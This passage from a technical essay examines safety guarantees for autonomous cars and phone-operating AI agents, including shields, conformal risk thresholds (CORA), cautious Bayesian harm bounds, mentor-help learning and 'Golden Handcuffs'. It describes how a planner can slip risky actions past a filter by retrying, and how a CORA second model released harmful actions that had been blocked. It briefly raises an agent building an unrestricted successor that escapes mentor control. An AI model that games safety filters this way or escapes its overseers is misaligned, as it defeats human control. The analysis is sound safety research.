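Suppose that the model's probabilities for the next step are off by at most $e$. More precisely, for any state, action and set of possible next states, the true probability of landing in that set differs from the model's by no more than $e$. Let $D_h(s)$ be the true probability of disaster within $h$ steps under some policy, and let $\hat D_h(s)$ and $\hat P$ be the model's versions of $D_h(s)$ and $P$. Then

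$$D_h(s)-\hat D_h(s) = \sum_{s'}\big[P(s' \mid s,a)-\hat P(s' \mid s,a)\big]\hat D_{h-1}(s') + \sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\big[D_{h-1}(s')-\hat D_{h-1}(s')\big].$$

The first sum is the new error from this step, which is at most $e$ because $\hat D_{h-1}$ lies between 0 and 1. The second sum is an average of the errors for the remaining $h-1$ steps, so it is no larger than the largest of them. Each step therefore adds at most $e$, and over $H$ steps the estimated disaster probability can be off by up to $He$ in either direction.

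The error can be that large. If a disaster happens with probability $e$ at every step and the model leaves it out, the estimated risk is zero, but the true risk over $H$ steps is $1-(1-e)^H$, which is close to $He$ when $He$ is small.

Even the 1% limit in Heck and colleagues' experiments requires an accurate model. Over 100 steps, an error of one in 10,000 per step could add a full percentage point to the risk and use up the whole limit. A car that makes 36,000 decisions an hour needs much greater accuracy:

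| Target per hour | Error per decision that could double the risk | Error per decision that could add 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ (human drivers) | $2.8 \times 10^{-11}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| $10^{-9}$ (Mobileye's target) | $2.8 \times 10^{-14}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ |

Measuring a car's risk per step takes just as much driving as counting deaths, even though the car takes many steps. By the rule of three, ruling out an unmodelled disaster with a probability of $2.8 \times 10^{-14}$ per step requires about $10^{14}$ steps without one. At ten steps a second, that is three billion hours of driving.

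The bound is often too pessimistic because it treats every error as if it could turn a safe step into a disaster. If the model is wrong about whether a car will be 20 or 21 centimetres from the lane marking, the risk hardly changes. Engineers can therefore focus on the probabilities of moving into dangerous states.

It also helps if the model's probabilities have small percentage errors. If each is within 1% of its true value, the estimated probability of disaster over 100 steps is off by a factor of at most about 2.7, however small the true probability is. But engineers would have to know the chance of a pedestrian stepping out to within 1% of its true value, and the model would have to include every way a disaster could happen, such as a person lying under the car, as in the Cruise crash.

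### A search finds the underestimated risks

Errors do more damage when a system can propose many actions. Suppose a planner considers 100 actions, each with a true risk of $10^{-4}$, and the shield permits only those with an estimated risk below $10^{-6}$. It should block all 100. But suppose each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, so that the logarithm (base 10) of the estimate follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A true risk of $10^{-4}$ appears below $10^{-6}$ if the error is at least two standard deviations too low, which happens 2.3% of the time. The chance that at least one of the 100 actions passes is

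$$1-(1-0.023)^{100} \approx 0.90.$$

| Actions considered | Average number that pass | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 21% |
| 100 | 2.3 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 23 | nearly 100% |

The lowest of the 100 estimates is typically about $3 \times 10^{-7}$, which is 300 times too low. In a test on randomly chosen actions, the shield would block 97.7% of these dangerous ones, but a planner could usually get one through just by discarding blocked actions and trying others. The Road Runner program similarly found a way to die that its classifier didn't recognise.

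A relative limit gives no protection here, because it always permits the action with the lowest estimate. The effect is weaker if some of the candidates really are safe and the planner prefers them. But planners usually choose the most useful permitted action, and a risky manoeuvre is often faster.

Lowering the limit lets fewer dangerous actions through but blocks more acceptable ones. To keep a dangerous action's chance of passing below 5%, the limit would have to be about $5 \times 10^{-8}$, which is 2,000 times lower than the true risk of the actions it is meant to block. The shield would then also block about 60% of the actions with a true risk of $10^{-7}$, which is well below the original limit.

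Better estimates help much more. If the standard deviation is a factor of three instead of ten, the chance that any of the 100 actions passes falls from 90% to about 0.14%. If it stays at a factor of ten, requiring each action to also pass a check based on a second estimate with independent errors would reduce the chance from 90% to about 5%. But like Mobileye's three subsystems, two estimators may make the same mistakes, especially if they were trained on the same data.

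### Setting a limit from labelled data

*Conformal prediction* uses labelled examples to set a cut-off, and its guarantee doesn't depend on how accurate the underlying model is. Suppose a neural network estimates an aircraft's position from a camera image, and engineers have 99 new images with known positions. They give each image a score, which is higher when the network gave the true position a lower probability. They then use the 95th lowest score as the cut-off.

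A new image from the same source is equally likely to score anywhere in the ranking, so there is a 95% chance that its score is no higher than the cut-off. The system lists every position that scores at or below the cut-off, so the list has at least a 95% chance of including the true position. This holds even if the network is poor, although the lists are then longer.

The argument assumes that the new image is *exchangeable* with the others, meaning that every ordering of the 100 images was equally likely. This assumption would fail if the engineers collected their images in sunshine and the aircraft then taxied in the rain.

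Scarbro and colleagues combined this method with a shield for a simulated aircraft that must follow a taxiway's centre line. The network sorts each image into one of 15 combinations of position and heading. The shield permits an action only if it is safe enough for every combination on the list. They collected 5,500 images with a small simulated robot in place of an aircraft, and set aside 15% each for calibration and testing.

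The method generally made the aircraft less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far than it was with a shield that used only the network's best guess. With lists of possible states that included the true state 95% of the time, the aircraft rarely got stuck and completed its task more often. At 99% and above, the lists were longer, and often no action was safe in every listed state. The aircraft then got stuck so often that it completed its task less often than with the best-guess shield.

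These results don't guarantee safety for the whole journey. If perception errors are independent, a 95% chance of including the true state at each step means a 79% chance of at least one miss in 30 steps. A miss need not cause an accident, but it means the shield's calculation leaves out the true state. Perception errors are also hard to measure because the test set has only about 55 images for each of the 15 states. An error that affects 1% of the images of one state is more likely than not to be absent from the test set.

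The shield also changes which images the camera records. Scarbro and colleagues calibrated on images from random positions, but an aircraft that follows a shield visits some positions far more often than others. They suggest collecting new images with the shield running, recalibrating and repeating. Whether this restores the guarantee is a question they leave to future work.

### CORA and phone-operating agents

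*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to AI agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Its lead author, Yushi Feng of the University of Hong Kong, is not the Feng of the Michigan simulation study. Before each action, a trained model gives the action a risk score between 0 and 1, based on the screen and the user's original request. If the score is at or below a threshold, the agent carries out the action. If the score is higher, a second model recommends stopping, asking the user or reconsidering.

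They choose the threshold from $n$ labelled steps. Let $s_i$ be the score of step $i$, and let $\ell_i$ be 1 if the action would be harmful and 0 otherwise. For a harm budget $\alpha$, they use the highest threshold $\tau$ for which

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i \le \tau\}+1\right) \le \alpha.$$

The sum counts the harmful actions the agent would have carried out, and the extra 1 assumes the next action will be harmful too. If the next step is exchangeable with the labelled ones, the agent carries out a harmful action on it with probability at most $\alpha$. With 1,075 labelled steps and a budget of 5%, the threshold can let through at most 52 harmful actions.

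In a test on 1,075 steps with that budget, the agent carried out 90% of the proposed actions without intervention, and 2.4% of all steps were both harmful and carried out. Another test at the same threshold included the second model's decisions, and the share of steps that were harmful and carried out rose to 5.7%, above the budget. The paper's percentages imply that the agent carried out about 36 more actions in the second test, and about 35 more harmful ones. This suggests that the second model released harmful actions that the threshold had blocked. The conformal guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it covers only actions that pass the threshold.

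Feng and colleagues also wrote 150 tasks designed to lead to harm, such as sharing a file of passwords or obeying a malicious pop-up. Harmful actions made up 4.4% of all steps with CORA and 3.6% for one of the agents without it. CORA let through 80% of actions, compared with 44% for the other agent. Of the actions carried out, 5.3% were harmful with CORA and 6.4% with the other agent. CORA may therefore offer a better trade-off between safety and usefulness, but it didn't reduce total harm in this comparison.

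The evaluation's labels add some uncertainty because an AI judge produced them, and some of its instructions were to treat a step as harmless when the evidence was insufficient. The guarantee applies only to labelled harm, so harmful steps that were labelled harmless don't count against the budget.

Very small budgets need a lot of data. Even if no harmful action passes, the left side of the inequality is $1/(n+1)$, so 1,075 steps can't support a budget below about one in 1,000. A budget of one in a million requires 999,999 labelled steps, with no harmful action among those that pass. This is a third of the number the rule of three gives, because the conformal guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over possible sets of labelled steps, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold with a true risk above the budget.

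### An average over situations

A 5% budget limits harm across all steps taken together, so an agent can meet it and still be much riskier in particular situations. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 steps are payments, and the agent gets every payment wrong but does everything else correctly. It meets the budget, but a user who asks it to make a payment is certain to be harmed.

The budget can also be misleading when an agent abstains often, because the average includes the steps on which it did nothing. If the agent carries out only 10% of its proposed actions, harm on 5% of all steps means that half of the actions it carries out are harmful.

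Engineers could set a separate threshold for payments, but they would have only the labelled payments to calibrate it with, and fifty payments can't support a budget below 2%. Dividing the data by app or by amount leaves even fewer examples in each group. There may be no examples of a specific action on a specific screen, so engineers who want a guarantee about it have to assume that similar screens carry similar risks. A shield for a car has the same problem with rare situations, such as pulling over after a collision.

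The guarantee can also fail when the mix of situations changes. Suppose 1% of messaging steps and 20% of payment steps are harmful and carried out, and the calibration data is one-tenth payments and the rest messaging. The average rate in that data is 2.9%. If payments later make up half of the user's steps, the rate rises to 10.5%, although neither the agent nor the apps have changed.

Feng and colleagues propose giving more weight to calibration steps from apps that have become more common. In this example, each payment step would count five times as much as before, so the estimated risk would rise and the threshold would become stricter. But reweighting works only if the risk within each app stays the same. It can't correct for an app that was absent from the calibration data, and an update to a payment app could make the old labels misleading. Feng and colleagues therefore don't claim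 that reweighting restores the full guarantee.

If a blocked agent keeps proposing alternatives until one passes, the actions it carries out are no longer typical of the calibration data and are more likely to be ones whose risk the filter underestimates. A conformal threshold set on first proposals doesn't account for this. Engineers would have to calibrate on full sequences of proposals, with the same limit on attempts as the agent has in operation.

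### Abstaining in a car

CORA's calibration treats abstaining as harmless. A strict enough threshold can therefore always reduce the measured harm to zero, and tightening the threshold never increases it. Treating abstention as harmless is reasonable for a phone, since a payment screen can usually wait while the user answers a question, but abstaining too often still annoys users. On another benchmark, MobileRisk, CORA caught 76% of the unsafe cases but also flagged 54% of the safe ones.

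A car that blocks an action has to do something else, such as braking. If $b$ is the probability that the replacement causes a catastrophe, the expected harm on a step becomes

$$\Pr(\text{harmful and permitted}) + b \times \Pr(\text{blocked}).$$

Tightening the threshold reduces the first term but increases the second, so the strictest threshold may not be the safest. In the 1,075-step test, CORA blocked 10% of actions. A car that makes ten decisions a second and blocks the same share would brake about once a second. Even if each intervention had only a one in a billion chance of killing somebody, they would cause $3.6 \times 10^{-6}$ deaths an hour, more than three times Mobileye's figure for human drivers. An engineer using this method in a car therefore also has to estimate $b$ for the particular moments when the shield would intervene.

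## Cautious bounds on harm when the true rate is unknown

CORA's guarantee covers the average over many steps, but a car about to brake needs a limit on the risk of that one action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a bound for single actions that doesn't require knowing the true risk. The system keeps several hypotheses about how the world works, weights them by the evidence, and judges each action by a plausible hypothesis that makes it look dangerous.

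They compare this to a committee of experts whose theories all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if the right member is in the minority. Relying on the most pessimistic member is safe, but one member with a far-fetched theory could then veto everything, so the rule also has to account for how plausible each theory is.

As an invented example, suppose a car's sensors report a flat object in its lane. Under the first hypothesis, which has a weight of 0.99, such reports nearly always come from litter, and driving on has a $10^{-6}$ chance of killing somebody. Under the second, with a weight of 0.01, one report in ten comes from a person lying in the road, so the risk is $10^{-1}$. The average risk is

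$$0.99 \times 10^{-6} + 0.01 \times 10^{-1} \approx 10^{-3}.$$

The cautious value is $10^{-1}$, a hundred times higher. With a limit of 1%, a rule based on the average would let the car drive on, but the cautious rule would stop it.

If the weights are right, the average is the better estimate, because it matches the long-run share of such cases in which somebody dies. The cautious value protects against wrong weights. If the correct weight for the second hypothesis were 0.2, the true average would be 2%, above the limit, while the cautious value would still be 10%.

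### Independent and dependent data

Let $x$ be the situation together with the proposed action, and let $r_t(\tau, x)$ be the probability of harm that hypothesis $\tau$ assigns to $x$ after $t$ observations. Let $\tau^*$ be the true hypothesis. Each hypothesis starts with a prior weight $P(\tau)$, and its weight after the observations is proportional to $P(\tau)$ times the probability it assigned to them.

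The simpler bound is for independent observations from a source that never changes. Let $\tilde\tau$ be the hypothesis with the largest product of weight and harm probability. After enough observations,

$$r_t(\tau^*, x) \le r_t(\tilde\tau, x).$$

The bound holds because, with enough independent data, the true hypothesis outweighs every other. If $\tilde\tau$ has a smaller weight than the true hypothesis but a larger product of weight and harm probability, its harm probability must be higher. In the example, the products are about $10^{-6}$ for the first hypothesis and $10^{-3}$ for the second, so the rule uses the second's harm probability, $10^{-1}$. It would switch to the first only if the second's weight fell below about $10^{-5}$.

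The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, so a designer can't tell when the protection begins. A car's observations also aren't independent, because its earlier actions affect what it observes.

The second bound allows for dependent data and holds from the start. List the hypotheses from the most to the least likely, and keep each one whose weight is at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and those above it. Call the resulting set $I^\alpha$. Let $\delta$ be the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every time $t$ and for every action,

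$$r_t(\tau^*, x) \le \max_{\tau \in I^\alpha} r_t(\tau, x).$$

The proof relies on the fact that data generated by the true hypothesis rarely lower its weight by much. One divided by that weight doesn't rise on average, so the chance that this quantity ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true hypothesis therefore always keeps at least $\delta$ times its prior weight and stays in the set.

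In the car example, the dangerous hypothesis counts only if $\alpha$ is at most 0.01. If its prior weight was also 0.01 and the designer accepts a $\delta$ of 5%, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.0005. Suppose engineers check recorded reports of flat objects by hand. After 29 in a row turn out to be litter, the dangerous hypothesis drops out of the set. If one report in ten really came from a person, 29 in a row would all be litter about 5% of the time, which is the accepted $\delta$.

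So the bound still requires data. If the dangerous hypothesis is that one report in 100,000 comes from a person, it takes about 300,000 checks to drop it, as the rule of three would suggest.

The overall risk of a permitted action can be as high as the limit plus $\delta$, so a limit of one in a million is of little use when $\delta$ is 5%. Lowering $\delta$ to one in a million brings $\alpha$ below $10^{-8}$ in this example, and even very implausible hypotheses can then block an action.

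### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent. An arm's average payout is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, and individual payouts vary randomly around that average. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. There are 1,024 possible lists, few enough to calculate every weight exactly. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

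A comparison rule that knew the hidden list had almost no explosions when the limit was strict. When the limit was 10% per pull, it had many, because 25 pulls at 10% each carry a 93% chance of at least one explosion. The rule based on the average risk had no explosions at strict limits and frequent ones at loose limits, and it generally earned less than the rule that knew the list.

The cautious rule for dependent data rejected almost every arm when $\alpha$ was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely rejected any arms, and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as the average, sometimes slightly better or worse. The rule for independent data, whose assumptions don't hold here, was as cautious as the other rule with a very small $\alpha$.

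These results don't strongly favor the cautious rule over the plain average. Each hidden list starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. The settings that earned a reasonable reward therefore probably had no useful guarantee. With a large $\alpha$, the rule usually underestimated the risk of arms that had a 50% chance of exploding. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems, because the theorem doesn't limit how far the cautious value can exceed the true risk.

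### A true hypothesis and a trustworthy search

The guarantee requires the true hypothesis to be on the system's list. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which it isn't. A fair coin is tossed repeatedly, but the system considers only two hypotheses, say a 60% and a 40% chance of heads. Both are wrong, yet the weight on each comes arbitrarily close to 100% infinitely often.

For independent data, they note that the hypotheses closest to the truth can take the place of the true one. But "closest" means best at predicting the data as a whole. A driving model that left out people lying in the road would predict almost every recorded second correctly but still be badly wrong about the Cruise car's pull-over. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned forum post, argues that checking whether the list contains an adequate model of the world is the same problem the bound was meant to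 solve. That seems right for a system that can meet any situation, though engineers could look for missing hypotheses in a system that faces a narrower range of situations.

The true hypothesis also needs enough prior weight. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, suggests a prior weight proportional to $2^{-\ell}$ for a hypothesis that takes $\ell$ bits to write down. A true hypothesis of 100 bits would then start at about $10^{-30}$. This requires a much smaller $\alpha$, so dropping the dangerous hypothesis in the car example would take about 640 checks instead of 29. That is still feasible, but if one report in 100,000 came from a person, it would take nearly seven million checks.

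The calculation has to be reliable and fast. Estimating the average mostly requires finding the likely hypotheses, whereas the cautious rule requires searching for dangerous ones, which Bengio and colleagues consider much more difficult. If the search misses one, the estimate may be too low. They suggest training a neural network to do most of the computation in advance, but its errors then become part of the bound, and a planner that keeps proposing actions may find some for which the network is wrong. Their other open problems are how to work with partial theories, since a complete one would be too large, and how to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into something that can be assigned a probability.

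In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a blog post about the paper, Bengio argues that more computing power should bring the estimates closer to the exact Bayesian values without requiring more data. If so, safety could improve as computing power grows. But more computing power can't add a hypothesis missing from the list, and a car has only a tenth of a second to use that power.

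### When every action is over the limit

In the bandit experiment, the episode simply ended if the rule rejected every arm. A moving car can't do that. Suppose the car in the example has a lorry close behind it and traffic in the next lane, and the limit is $10^{-4}$:

| Action | Risk if it is nearly always litter (weight 0.99) | Risk if one in ten is a person (weight 0.01) | Average | Cautious value |
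|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.0010 | 0.1 |
| Swerve | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.0022 | 0.02 |
| Brake hard | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.0030 | 0.005 |

All three actions exceed the limit by either measure, so the rule rejects them all and the car has to rank them instead. The two measures rank the actions in opposite orders. The cautious value favours braking, but if the weights are right, braking kills three times as many people as continuing. Braking becomes safer than continuing once the second hypothesis's weight reaches about 3%. The best action therefore depends on whether that weight is 1% or 3%, although the cautious rule was meant to avoid relying on such exact weights.

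The worst hypothesis can also differ between actions. Braking may be most dangerous if the lorry driver is distracted, and swerving if there is a motorcycle in the blind spot. Ranking actions by their cautious values then compares risks under different hypotheses. Each action's bound still holds, but the action with the lowest bound isn't necessarily the safest.

The group's later work deals with part of this problem. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the guardrail rejects actions above a harm threshold and can also point to the safest option. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compare the harm from giving an answer with the harm from withholding it. They use log-odds, $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and withhold the answer if

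$$\operatorname{logit} P(H \mid \text{answer}) - \operatorname{logit} P(H \mid \text{withhold})$$

reaches a threshold, where $H$ is the harmful event. For small risks, this is a limit on the ratio of the two risks, so a threshold of 0.69 blocks any answer that at least doubles the risk.

This comparison is only useful if the alternative is reasonably safe. If withholding an action left a car on a course with a 10% chance of killing somebody, the rule would permit a manoeuvre with a 9% chance, even when braking had a 0.5% chance. The 2026 paper acknowledges that it assumes withholding is the conservative option, that situations where withholding is risky need a separate analysis, and that a system taking actions needs a cautious default. It also warns that the risks from individually acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable total.

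The main theorem of the 2026 paper gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way. The bound is the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training errors, and the most that training can multiply this share. The paper gives reasons to expect the product to be small but does not measure it. The bound also doesn't cover harm from mistakes caused only by a lack of data, which is the most likely reason a car would misjudge an object it had never seen.

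### Learning when to ask for help

A system that doesn't know which action is safe could ask somebody who does. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a system that can ask a mentor at any step. The mentor shows what they would do, and the system does the same. If the system acts alone, it never learns how risky its choice was. Plaut and colleagues measure success by *regret*, the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the system's. They want regret to approach zero as the number of steps grows, while the system asks less and less often.

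To learn anything from an answer, the system has to apply it to other situations. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at this step after action $a$ in situation $x$, and let $m(x)$ be the mentor's choice. Plaut and colleagues assume that

$$|\mu(x, m(x)) - \mu(x, m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

The mentor's choice in one situation is thus nearly as safe in a similar one, and $L$ sets how quickly that choice becomes less reliable as the situations become less similar.

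Plaut and colleagues prove that even under this assumption, a system that asks less and less often can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal intervals, with the safe action varying unpredictably from one interval to the next. If $L$ is 1, the wrong action carries an average risk of one in 40,000. With 1,000 questions, the system learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the intervals and guesses in the rest. Over a million steps it guesses wrong about 450,000 times, which causes about 11 catastrophes on average.

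They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Their algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight that falls when the policy's action differs from the mentor's, and it usually follows one of the heavily weighted policies. It queries the mentor occasionally at random, and also whenever the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor took the proposed action. The proof multiplies a bound on the number of mistakes, which the weights keep low, by a bound on the harm from each mistake. That harm is small because the system acts alone only near a situation in which the mentor chose the same action.

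After $T$ steps, in situations described by $n$ numbers, the regret shrinks roughly in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the share of steps with a question in proportion to $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows only how the bounds scale:

| Numbers describing a situation | Regret after a million steps | Share of steps with a question | Extra driving needed to halve the regret |
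|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 8 times as much |
| 3 | 0.14 | 37% | 128 times as much |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 2 million times as much |

Ten numbers are too few to describe a busy junction. A real system might do much better than these worst-case bounds, but the bounds can't justify letting a car drive alone.

Similarity is also hard to judge on the road. A school bus with its stop arm out looks much like one with its arm in, but a car must stop only for the first. Plaut and colleagues point out that the algorithm only needs a measure of how unfamiliar a situation is. That measure must still register a large difference between the two buses, or the system won't ask for help when it should.

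The 2024 model compares the system and the mentor in the same sequence of situations. If a car enters a bend too fast, the model compares its driving with what the mentor would do at that speed, even though the mentor would have slowed down earlier. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) correct this by letting the mentor follow their own path from the same starting point. They prove that the average loss per step and the share of steps on which the system asks for help both approach zero, even if some mistakes are permanent. The number of steps this takes still rises exponentially with the number of dimensions.

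### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a way to make a system wary of anything new. The system's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that a reward as low as $-L$ is possible, where $L$ is now a very large number. After a long run of good rewards, it believes an untried scheme could raise its rewards only a little but could lower them a great deal.

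The system normally takes the action with the highest expected reward. If that expected reward falls to $-1$ or below, a mentor takes over for the next step. Let $p$ be the probability the system gives to receiving a reward of $-L$ forever. The expected reward is then at most $1 - (L+1)p$, so the mentor takes over whenever $p$ is at least $2/(L+1)$. If $L$ is a million, a chance of about two in a million is enough for the mentor to take over. The mentor also takes over at random times, less and less often, so that the system can learn from what the mentor does.

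The safety result concerns events that a short computer program can recognise. If the program for an event $E$ has $K(E)$ bits and

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a fixed constant $C$, the reward-seeking part of the system never causes $E$ before a mentor has done so. The system considers every world that a program can describe. One of these behaves normally until $E$ first happens and then gives $-L$ forever. No experience before $E$ can rule this world out, so the system keeps giving it some weight, and with a large enough $L$ that is sufficient to bring in a mentor.

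Each additional bit in the event's description doubles the required $L$, and a larger $L$ allows more interruptions. The expected number of safety handovers is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w},$$

where $w$ is the prior weight of the true world and $\gamma$ sets how far ahead the system looks. With an $L$ of a million, a horizon of about 100 steps ($\gamma = 0.99$) and a 100-bit true world, the limit is about seven billion steps, or 22 years of continuous driving at ten decisions a second. The actual number could be far lower.

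The random handovers would also leave a mentor in control about a quarter of the time, even after three years of continuous driving, on the schedule in the main theorem and with the same horizon. In return, the system eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost all times.

Nobody can run this system exactly, because its expected reward is not computable. Ebtekar and Cohen also acknowledge that it can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve a result that its mentors couldn't. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor could be unable to stop.

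### One second to decide

In both methods, the mentor's action takes effect in the same step in which the system asks, but people take longer to respond. The car from the earlier pedestrian example, travelling at 20 metres a second, needs 25 metres to stop. If it asks for help when an obstacle is 45 metres away, it has one second left to start braking, so a helper who needs three seconds to understand the scene and respond will be too late. The car covers 60 metres in three seconds, so it would have to ask when the obstacle is at least 85 metres away, before it is clear that there is a problem. It would then ask much more often, and the requests could form a backlog, as they did for Waymo during the power cut.

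The car also has to do something while it waits. Let $a$ be the risk of acting alone, $h$ the risk if the helper answers in time, $b$ the risk if they don't, and $q$ the chance that they do. Asking is safer only if

$$q\,h + (1-q)\,b < a.$$

Suppose a car's risk is 1% if it acts alone, 0.1% if a helper answers in time, and 2% if it waits for an answer that comes too late. Asking is then worthwhile only if the answer arrives in time in more than about 53% of cases, even though a timely answer cuts the risk tenfold.

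The Golden Handcuffs result guarantees only that a mentor causes an event first, not that the event doesn't happen. If the car hands over control half a second before hitting a pedestrian, the mentor is in control at impact and the theorem still holds. Ebtekar and Cohen note that mentors inherit the consequences of earlier actions. Preventing the crash would require describing the last moment at which it was avoidable as a simple event, but that moment depends on the speed, the road surface and everybody nearby.

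Ebtekar and Cohen allow the mentor to be a trusted AI policy instead of a person. A braking program could fill this role and respond within milliseconds, but it would then be a fallback manoeuvre, with its own risk to estimate.

Mentors who make mistakes weaken both guarantees. Plaut and colleagues compare the system only with its mentor, so it can learn to be as dangerous as the mentor. They also assume the mentor's policy is fixed, but a tired person may answer the same question differently an hour later. A wrong answer can also spread to similar situations. For example, a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that it was not facing a school bus with active signals. That answer affected one car, but a system that learned from it might drive past other buses without asking.

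Golden Handcuffs tolerates some mistakes by mentors, because an event still counts as fairly new after it has happened a few times. If $L$ is a thousand times the minimum for an event, mentors would have to cause it 36 times before the reward-seeking part could do so. This protects against the reward-seeking part copying the mentors' mistakes, but mentors can still cause harm when they make them.

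A car that asks for help once an hour can match the human rate of $10^{-6}$ deaths an hour only if no more than one answer in a million leads to a death, even if the car never makes a fatal mistake on its own. By the rule of three, showing that a helper is this reliable takes three million answers without a death.
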